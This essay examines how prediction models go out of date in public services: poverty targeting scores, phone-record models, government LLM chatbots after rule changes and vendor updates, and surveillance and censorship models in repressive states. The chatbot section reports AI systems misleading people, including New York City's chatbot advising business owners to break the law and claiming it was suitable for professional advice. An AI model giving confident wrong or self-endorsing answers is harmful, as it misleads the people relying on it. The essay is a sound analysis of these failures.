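In Afghanistan, the estimates from slow-moving inputs missed about 70% to 100% of the increase in poverty. Deep learning did not solve the problem, because no method can detect a fall in income from data that the fall hasn't affected. In Rwanda, where the economy grew between 2005/06 and 2010/11, all four types did well with the usual inputs. Families with more money buy things and improve their houses, so the inputs rose with living standards. Yoshida's *The evolution of SWIFT* describes asset ownership as hard to reverse. A poverty model can therefore perform well through years of growth and then fail in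 the first recession, when a government most needs it.

The inputs that helped can change within weeks, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week and how it rated its own economic situation. The World Bank researchers also recommend questions about food shortages and recent work. The usual inputs, such as housing, don't record a loss of income, so their link to poverty changes when households lose income. A question about meat partly records that loss, so the relationship the model learned between its inputs and poverty may still hold.

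This works only if the link between the new input and living standards is stable. If meat disappears from the shops because of a cattle disease, well-off families will stop eating it too, and the model will overstate poverty. For some foods the link is reversed, because people buy more of them as they become poorer. Estimating a poverty rate is harder than estimating average living standards, since the rate also depends on how much living standards vary among families with the same answers. A model can therefore estimate the average correctly and still get the number below the poverty line wrong.

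Afghanistan also shows how long such an estimate can go unchecked. The last official household survey before the change of regime in August 2021 was in 2019/20. *Updating Poverty in Afghanistan Using the SWIFT-Plus Methodology*, by Barriga Cabanillas, Chawla and colleagues, estimates poverty after that survey by combining a model trained on it with fast-changing inputs from a later, shorter survey. The method had worked for 2016/17, but researchers know this only because a full consumption survey took place that year.

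Answers to questions about eating meat are also less reliable when money depends on them. A family applying for benefits can gain by lying, unlike one answering a national poverty survey, and officials can check a family's roof more easily than what it ate last week. Information about lost jobs may be a better way to decide who receives benefits. *Shooting a Moving Target* (Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a random sample of households from Colombia's social registry, which covers about half the population.

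A standard poverty test left out 30% of eligible households in 2019 and 35% in 2020, during the pandemic. Over half of the households had a job disrupted in 2020, and these disruptions reduced income per person by 47%. Updating the registry when families lost possessions barely helped. Resurveying households may be the right remedy when data goes out of date gradually, but in this crisis the registry collected the wrong kind of information.

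Two other changes did help. Including job losses and other shocks in the model reduced the number of eligible households left out. With payments kept at the same size, this raised welfare by 13% and cost 8% more. Welfare here counts extra money as worth more to poorer people. The gains remained when Beuermann and colleagues allowed for people who falsely report losing work. Raising the cut-off to 1.3 times the extreme poverty line raised welfare by 32% and cost 36% more. This needs no new model or data, so a government can do it in the first week of a crisis.

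### Neighbours and phone records

Some programmes ask the community who is poor. In 2007, about sixty villages and urban neighbourhoods around Nouna in Burkina Faso chose households to receive half-price health insurance. Each community agreed on what counts as poverty and elected three people who knew the community well. Working separately, the three sorted cards with the households' names and picked the poorest 30%. Researchers also calculated proxy means test scores for 2007 and measured the same households' consumption in 2007, 2008 and 2009.

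Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2023) found in *The dynamics of poverty targeting* that the proxy means test initially identified poor households more accurately than communities did, but that the two methods were equally accurate 12 and 30 months later. Their earlier working paper, *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (2020), had found communities more accurate after 12 months, but that difference could have been due to chance.

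The working paper suggests why the communities' choices held up better over time. Neighbours considered things the test left out, such as movable possessions, and seem to have known things the researchers never recorded. Adding the community's choice to 26 recorded facts improved predictions of poverty a year later by 25%, but did not improve predictions of poverty in 2007.

Part of the test's early lead was probably due to overfitting, because the researchers first judged it on the same 2007 households they had fitted it to. Some of its later decline would then reflect the loss of that advantage rather than the test going out of date. More than half of the poorest 30% in 2007 were no longer in that group a year later, and after 30 months neither method did much better in the villages than random selection.

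Communities can also choose badly. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, warn that local elites may steer selection and that people may feel ashamed to be publicly ranked as poor. *Hit and Miss*, a report published by the Church of Sweden, found that a Rwandan programme that relied on community selection missed 97% of the people it was meant to reach, the worst result of any scheme it examined.

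Phone records are another alternative, and they seem well suited to the problem of outdated data because the phone company collects new records every day. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a poverty test six or more years out of date might be less accurate than a prediction from phone use. An up-to-date test is about ten points more accurate, but at a loss of 1.7 points a year, that advantage would be gone after about six years.

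But models based on phone use also go out of date. In *Time Is (Not) Money*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) surveyed 505 phone users in Haiti in 2018 and again in April 2021. They trained a model to predict an index of household possessions from phone use, then applied it to new phone records about two years later.

| Model and test data | Correlation with actual wealth | Share of variation explained |
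|---|---|---|
| Old model, first survey | 0.44 | 19% |
| Old model, second survey | 0.37 | 13% |
| Retrained model, second survey | 0.32 | 10% |

According to the paper's abstract, the old model was 15% to 30% worse than one trained on the second survey. But in the paper's results, the retrained model did worse than the old one. The 15% to 30% figure roughly matches the old model's decline in performance from the first survey to the second.

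If old weights had been the main problem, retraining should have helped. It seems more likely that phone records had become less informative about wealth, or that the second survey measured wealth less well. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues point out that people were moving to apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages don't appear in the phone company's records, and that the pandemic had changed how people used their phones. The study included only 505 people, who were wealthier and better educated than those who dropped out, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Still, the result suggests that an agency should compare a retrained model with the old one before switching.

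### Benefits that need no score

Critics of poverty scores argue that the errors are too large even when the scores are new. Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias report in *Exclusion by Design* that the errors usually exceed 50%. The alternative is to pay everyone, or everyone in a broad group such as children or people over 65. Eligibility for an over-65 pension depends only on date of birth, which never changes.

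The obvious objection is cost. Suppose a country with a million households has $30 million a year for benefits. It can pay $100 each to 300,000 households with low scores, or $30 to every household. The table uses the error rates from Aiken and colleagues' draft.

| | Poorest 300,000 households that get money | Amount each gets | Total reaching the poorest 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date score | 189,000 | $100 | $18.9 million |
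| Eight-year-old score | 148,000 | $100 | $14.8 million |
| Paying everyone | 300,000 | $30 | $9.0 million |

Even when it is eight years old, the score sends far more money to the poorest group than a universal payment does, but slightly more than half of that group gets nothing. A government that mainly wants to move money to the poor should prefer the old score, but one that thinks leaving out a destitute family is worse than paying a comfortable one might prefer the universal payment. The cost of surveys also matters more when payments are this small. At the median price, surveying a million households and refitting the model would cost about $17 million, more than half of a year's budget.

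*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much targeting would save in 23 countries that contain half of the world's extremely poor people. Cutting extreme poverty there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year if governments based each household's payment on its recorded characteristics. This is 19% of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line.

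That universal payment is larger than it needs to be, however. If each country paid everyone just enough to reach the same 1%, the total would be about $327 billion. Most real programmes are simpler than the $170 billion version. They pay a fixed amount to those who qualify and nothing to the rest, and this approach would cost $243 billion. An ordinary yes-or-no score therefore saves about a quarter compared with the cheaper universal payment. In some of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, universal payments would cost little more than even the best targeted ones. The estimates for targeted programmes are based on current data about every household, so using a registry that is five or eight years old would save less.

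## Language models giving official answers after the rules change

Public bodies have begun to answer people's questions with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which learn to write from huge amounts of text. A model's answer about a benefit can become wrong overnight, when a new rule takes effect, whereas a poverty score loses accuracy over years. This is concept drift, because the correct answer to the same question has changed. Governments publish new rules, usually before they take effect, so an agency can get the ground truth without waiting years or paying for random audits.

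### Cut-offs, documents and vendors

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, its training cut-off. A model with a cut-off in November 2024 may still be in use in 2026, after many laws and prices have changed. An agency can add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and passes them to the model. These passages can contain newer rules only if someone has updated the documents. The model's supplier can also replace it, or alter it under the same name. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new vendor versions and changed documents can both alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its own code.

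Looking up the current rules for each question makes up for a model's old training cut-off, provided the search finds the right rule and the page is up to date. It doesn't protect an agency from a vendor's changes to the model, because a new version may interpret the same page differently, refuse more questions or reply in another format.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City (2023) announced its chatbot in October 2023 and promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested it and published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. According to the chatbot's answers, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and restaurants could refuse cash. All of this is illegal in New York,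 with minor exceptions. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

At least some of these errors did not come from later rule changes. Shops have had to accept cash since November 2020, almost three years before the launch, so the chatbot's answer about cash was wrong from the first day. *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, Reuters, April 2024) reported that the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16 at the start of the year. This is the only reported error that clearly came from a later change, since the answer would have been correct at launch. Why the chatbot still gave the old figure is unknown, because neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters's questions about it. The model may have relied on old training text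 or on a web page that nobody had updated.

Within days of the investigation, the city told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. Entrepreneur retested it that week and found that some answers were now correct, but those about cash and the minimum wage were still wrong.

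In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a city analysis in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot refused once and then answered in detail.

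The city and the auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 rated the answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of these users were dissatisfied. The city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, in effect counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure measures accuracy, because people who rate answers aren't typical and a business owner often can't tell that an answer is wrong. The city also claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The Comptroller recalculated it using all the questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, but still relied on the city's judgement of which answers were accurate. To settle this, someone independent would have had to check a random sample of answers against the law.

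Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it had cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

### Answers about amended laws

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) report an experiment on German law that could separate the effects of old training text from those of old documents. Nobody ran such an experiment on New York's chatbot. The researchers had a language model write questions about provisions that changed after 1 November 2024, later than the training cut-offs of the two models they tested. Legal experts checked the questions and accepted 115. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 it would have needed a handwritten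 signature. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with a legal expert's.

| What the model could use | GPT-5.1, correct outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Its training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Only laws in force on the date in question | 83% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which guessing would get right about half the time. GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing because the researchers kept only questions to which the old law gives the wrong answer. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question when relying only on its training. The researchers told the models to decline if they had too little information, but GPT-5.1 never declined and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

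The best results came from software that read the date in the question and, before searching, removed every version of the law not in force on that date. Accuracy fell substantially without this filter. The filter also matters for older cases. An appeal against a decision from 2012 may depend on the law in 2012, so an assistant that always looks up the current rule would get some old cases wrong. On questions like these, web search did markedly worse for cases from before late 2014 than for later ones. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) also found that models strongly favour newer law, and that simple hints about dates help.

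Outdated figures can look plausible. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models for three income limits in Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, in all 50 states and Washington, DC. The models had no access to documents and did little or no reasoning before they answered. They gave the correct limit for parents in only 21% to 28% of responses. For about a quarter of the 51 places, each model gave the same figure from an earlier year twice, so asking again would not have exposed the error. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's limit from 2018.

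### Pages that nobody reads

An AI summary can take an outdated rule from a government's own website. *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. The AI summary gave fees of £13 online and £40 by post, but since 1 February 2026 the fees for incorporating a company have been £100 and £124. The main government page was correct, but the summary had used a forgotten page on the same website. That page matched the search better because it mentioned charities.

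Few people saw such pages before, so few could be misled by them or report a mistake. The Department for Business and Trade, where Di Tunno and Starr work, looked for guidance pages with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150 and redirected them. GOV.UK, the government's website, had about 700,000 pages in 2024. The department is also testing a plan to review guidance at least every six months. That could still leave an old fee online for almost six months, so a rule change should also prompt an update.

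Retrieving documents can make a model's answer worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led a model to change answers it had right without them. Larger models did better if the text stated when the old evidence had stopped applying, so an agency that must keep old pages should put an end date in their text.

### When the vendor changes the model

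In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, which a customer could not have detected by checking only the model's name.

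Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens when a customer moves from one version of a model to the next and changes nothing else. They asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade and type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
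|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made some answers worse, even where the average rose. These shares are probably higher than an agency would see on routine questions, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often neither always right nor always wrong. The last fall in the table was almost entirely due to formatting, and it shrank to 0.04 points when answers could depart slightly from the required format. Those formatting errors would still cause failures at an agency whose software requires an exact format.

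Updates seem to do more damage when an agency hasn't written down what it wants from a model's answers. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance on requirements missing from the written instructions was almost twice as likely to get much worse after an update as performance on stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support. A public body that wants every answer to include a helpline number should therefore ask for it explicitly, even if the current model already includes one.

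### How much newer models help

Newer models have reduced the problem. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about SNAP, the US food benefit, using grading criteria validated by SNAP policy experts. The models can search the web and ask follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68%, and by October 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 77%. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports similar progress on a hard question about whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can qualify.

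GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from GOV.UK guidance, also improved. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS credits both its data scientists and better models, so the models' share of the gain is unknown.

But a newer version is not always better at a particular job. On the SNAP test, GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5. Models also did worse on some recent rule changes, such as those for immigrants, but better on new work requirements, perhaps because people had written more about them online. Web search alone raised the average score by only about 4.5 points, partly because some answers depend on a local office's procedures, which no public page describes.

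### One model in many offices

Several public bodies may use the same model. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude, and *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the chatbot opened to the app's users in May 2026. The same month, Code for America (2026), a non-profit, announced Claude-based tools for US benefit caseworkers. A fault in how the model reads documents could affect both projects, but an outdated British web page won't affect an American caseworker, because the projects cover different rules and documents.

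Suppose a claimant asks a benefits office a question and checks the answer with a city helpline. Each gives a wrong answer to a share e of questions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each service's error rate, e, is 10% and the errors are independent, both services are wrong 1% of the time. If both use the same model and documents and always make the same errors, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1 and both are wrong 10% of the time. Each service is as accurate as before, but comparing their answers never exposes a mistake. A vendor's update can also make the same answers worse in every office on the same day, though a correction can reach every office just as quickly.

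Buying models from different vendors offers limited protection against errors. Vals AI found that strong and weak models from different companies mostly struggled at the same stages of a SNAP claim. A person who reads the rule is a more independent check.

### Asking the same questions after every change

An agency can write down a few hundred questions that people really ask, each with the relevant date and place, the correct answer and the law it comes from. When a rule changes, staff first correct the answers it affects, then put every question to the assistant again. The assistant's answers to the affected questions should change and the rest should stay the same. Staff should also repeat the test whenever the documents, instructions or model change, and on a regular schedule because a vendor may not announce every change.

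*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for a question x, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. If the type changes for 20 of 500 questions, D is 4%, and staff should read those 20 responses. D doesn't count a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both are answers. It also stays at zero if the law changes and the assistant keeps giving the old answer. Staff therefore also need to check every answer against the current law.

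A test's answer key can also go out of date. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions with answers taken from GOV.UK. If a page was outdated when the researchers copied it, or the rule has changed since, the test would mark an outdated answer correct. A test with a few hundred questions is easier to keep current.

Asking each question once is not enough to tell whether a model has changed, because its answers vary. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, there is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance that it will be right before an update and wrong after it, even if nothing has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed a test one day and failed it the next, and suggests that the vendor silently changed the model, though chance could also explain the result. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which asking once missed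 42% of the questions on which the models' behavior had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it hadn't.

Staff should retest every question in the test set, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies the ones most likely to go wrong. The set covers only questions that somebody thought of, so staff should also check a random sample of real conversations.

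In New York, a test question about cash payments could have exposed that error before the chatbot launched. A question about the minimum wage, with the expected answer updated to $16 at the start of 2024, could have exposed the outdated figure about three months before Reuters did. When auditors asked how the city had tested the chatbot, officials gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary didn't show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers.

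## Prediction models in repressive states and after a seizure of power

A government can't look up whether people support it, or what might make them protest, the way an agency can check a chatbot's answer about a benefit against the published rule. It has to infer people's views from what they say and do, and frightened people are careful about both. A model trained on their posts, survey answers and official records therefore learns partly from things people said to stay out of trouble.

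### How repression distorts the data

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of outside pressure. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. A crowd in the same square had cheered him in 1968, but this one jeered. Video of the speech shows his shock, and he was executed four days later.

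Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, begin with this speech and then work out how much a ruler can learn from public support. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular, and q the chance that people show support for an unpopular ruler anyway. People always show support for a popular one. Once the ruler has seen support, the chance that it is genuine is

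P(popular | support) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, visible support raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87%. In a harsh regime where q is 90%, it raises the chance to only 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing. Ronald Wintrobe, who wrote on the political economy of dictatorship, called this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think.

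Censors delete some of the criticism that people express, and officials adjust what they report. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how China built an online system for reporting disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When COVID-19 appeared, officials in Wuhan bypassed the system and kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that local officials may hide incidents if their superiors want stability, or exaggerate threats if their superiors want vigilance.

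Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 40% of people are unhappy with the government, but only 5% of those say so online. If everyone posts equally often, 2% of posts are critical. An analyst who reads 10 million posts instead of 10,000 will get a more precise estimate of that 2%, which is still far from 40%. Suppose half of the unhappy people then speak up in a crisis. Critical posts rise to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind. This change in the link between what people think and what they write is called concept drift, and the data used to fit a model in quiet years contains no examples of the new link.

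### A censorship model tested on censored data

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested how far this weakens AI as a tool of control. As Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post is. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the model became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises.

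Yang also tried to repair the model by adding data. More censored data, even in large amounts, barely improved it. Adding posts from Twitter, where Chinese speakers discussed similar subjects without censorship, improved accuracy significantly. This fits the explanation that the model lacked examples of what people say when they aren't afraid. Yang's abstract and Farrell's account report a loss of accuracy but not how large it was, so it is hard to judge whether it would be a nuisance or a serious weakness for a censor.

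Foreign data has limits too. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that people in China use coded language that differs from political talk on Western platforms, and that studies simulating the addition of foreign data found it did not fully make up for the biased data. Law, a former legislator and activist in Hong Kong's exiled democracy movement, hopes that censorship will fail, but the paper also shows how quickly censors can catch up. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion spiked on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it, and one WeChat user then found that a private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. A model may miss a new phrase for only a few hours before someone adds it to the list of censored terms.

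Censored text can also influence models built for purposes other than censorship. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings trained on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives from those trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Baidu Baike is also about 20 times as large, with over 27 million entries against 1.3 million (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies showing that government control of the media already affects what language models write, through their training data. A ruler who asked such a model what the public thinks might therefore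 get back some of the government's own propaganda.

Yang had these results by 2023, so the company's model is at least three years old. Today's large language models are usually trained on a great deal of uncensored text from around the world, including the kind that helped in the experiment. They are probably better at recognising unfamiliar euphemisms, so the loss that Yang found may be smaller for them, but they still can't detect opinions that people keep to themselves.

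### Whether AI deepens rulers' mistakes

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI could make rulers' misperceptions worse. In their view, every political system needs feedback on whether its policies work. Democracies get it from elections, the press and opposition parties, which are unreliable but hard for a leader to suppress. Autocracies suppress these sources, so a model that is supposed to measure the public mood is especially attractive to their rulers. But the leader's beliefs influence what engineers design the model to look for, which data they give it and how officials interpret the results. For example, a model that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records will pick out the groups that police already distrust. This can start the same feedback loop as in predictive policing, and citizens who see the mistake have no safe way to point it out.

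Each step is plausible, but the essay's evidence mostly concerns bad statistics rather than AI. Chinese officials manipulated economic figures and moved poor villagers into city apartments to meet poverty targets, and neither required a prediction model. Xi later questioned whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach, so the top leadership learned of at least some of these distortions. Farrell has since described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's study as a proper test of a similar idea. That study shows that repression can make a model less accurate, but not that a ruler with such a model understands the country less well than one without it. *AI as Governance* (Farrell, 2025) concludes that AI may help authoritarian governments sort through huge amounts of data and may reinforce their biases, and that there is far too little research on the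 question.

Rulers often know that public praise is unreliable, so they look for other information. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls whose results only officials see. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China leaves the internet open enough for the central government to monitor opinion while preventing people from using it to organise. Gehlbach and colleagues show mathematically that elections with some real competition can reveal discontent in a controlled way. These methods existed before AI, and a government that keeps them running can use them to check a model's output.

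Another source is records of payments and movements, which are harder to fake than opinions because people create them while doing things they need to do. Someone who praises the government in a survey still has to buy food and travel to work, and a sudden rise in cash withdrawals could be a sign of fear that people would hide in a survey. Repression therefore probably doesn't make every kind of data useless.

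But these records show what people do, not necessarily why, and people can leave their phones at home. Officials could also falsify the labels attached to the data, even if the movement data itself was accurate. During the pandemic, China's health codes used data on people's health and movements to give each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them travelling, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. A model trained on those codes would have counted the depositors as an infection risk.

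### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps a repressive government. It combines records of unrest in China with contracts in which local police bought facial recognition. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

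Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. Some weather makes protests more likely, and no police force controls it. In outline, their test is

unrest = αW + βA + γ(W × A) + other factors

W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the amount of facial recognition that local police had accumulated by the previous quarter. The estimated γ is negative, meaning that the same weather leads to less unrest where police have more of the technology. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects richer or more modern cities.

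One weakness is that the measure of unrest comes from GDELT, a database of events reported in the news, and local governments that buy more surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues caution that they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that repression makes AI useless to the state.

Facial recognition can help police contain a protest, but the government can't learn from it why people are angry. People's faces don't change with their opinions of the government, so hiding those opinions (preference falsification) doesn't make the model less accurate. Police can also check a match by confirming the identity of the person they stop. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks and laser pointers against cameras. These can defeat the model, but police can see them being used.

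Predicting which unknown person will become a threat is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99% accurate model that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Their argument that no amount of computing power can change this is too strong, because a model that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms. But the police would struggle to confirm such accuracy with only ten real cases to test the model on. If they detained everyone it flagged, they would also never learn which of those people would have done nothing.

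Cao, Li and Yue's *AI-tocracy* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found a similar split when it tested censorship software sold by a leading Chinese internet company. The software's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but it was good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A government can use those profiles to find and silence people even if the software often misjudges what they meant.

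A government that controls people well can still fail to anticipate what they will do. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper against the country's COVID-19 restrictions, which left censors no forbidden words to search for. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite extensive surveillance. The government lifted most restrictions in December, and police detained or pressured some protesters. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but it may well have helped police find the participants. Iran used cameras to detect women without headscarves, yet protests took place in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

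A ruler may therefore stay in power even if the government's prediction model is badly wrong about public opinion. In Gehlbach and colleagues' mathematical model, a very repressive ruler sends out the security forces whether or not there is a threat, because they are already in place and using them takes little extra effort. The model conveniently assumes that mobilising always works. If that is roughly right, the ruler has little reason to pay for accurate predictions, and most of the harm from wrong ones falls on the people whom the police wrongly detain.

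### After a coup

After a coup, the new rulers take over prediction models that were trained on data from life under the old government. No study seems to have followed a government's models through such a change, so any account of what happens to them has to rely on related cases.

People will probably change their behaviour first. The evidence comes from established repressive states, where people censor themselves, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Inferring that people would do the same within days or weeks of a coup is reasonable if soldiers are on the streets.

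A model's estimate of the danger can then fall just as people become more afraid. Suppose a police model covers 10,000 people. Before the coup, 2,000 of them go to political meetings, and 10% of these would join a protest if one broke out. Of the 8,000 who stay away, 1% would join. After the coup, 1,800 of the 2,000 stop going to meetings but keep their views.

| | People before | Would protest before | People after | Model's prediction after | Would protest after |
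|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to meetings | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Stay away | 8,000 | 80 | 9,800 | 98 | 260 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 280 | 10,000 | 118 | 280 |

The predicted number of protesters falls by 58%, although nobody has changed their mind. The model still assumes that only 1% of people who stay away from meetings would protest, but the true share is now 2.7%. Anyone monitoring the inputs would see attendance fall by 90% and know that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from those figures whether people were content or frightened.

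Models for taxes and benefits could fail in similar ways. Business owners who distrust the new rulers might move their sales into cash and not report them, and a tax formula can't score sales that never appear on a return. Families might avoid benefit offices because they don't want officials to know where they live. These are guesses about how people would react to a coup.

The staff who could notice such errors may be gone by then. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical theory in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, who then values loyalty over competence and becomes more likely to make a bad decision. The paper does not measure what happens to statisticians after coups. President Trump's dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows that unwelcome numbers can put an official's job at risk even under an elected government. New rulers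 who face no court or legislature could more easily close the whole office.

In the past, a large purge could have stopped the work of government, giving rulers a reason to keep experienced staff. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a warning that autocracies have so far needed people to carry out their orders, but might not once they have powerful AI. The warning is about cruel orders, which people sometimes refuse, but the same reasoning applies to error. If software can keep scoring tax returns and benefit claims without the officials, new rulers can dismiss them with no visible interruption. Beraja and colleagues' Chinese data point in this direction, because police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. In the ECPS interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos warns that AI that replaces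 officials handles average cases efficiently but puts minorities and unusual cases at a disadvantage. After a coup, many more cases would be unusual by the standards of the old data.

Retraining might hide the problem instead of fixing it. If police retrained the model in the example on arrests made after the coup, it would learn to predict whom the new government arrests. It could do this accurately and look well calibrated, even though the arrest data would leave out the 260 potential protesters who now stay at home.

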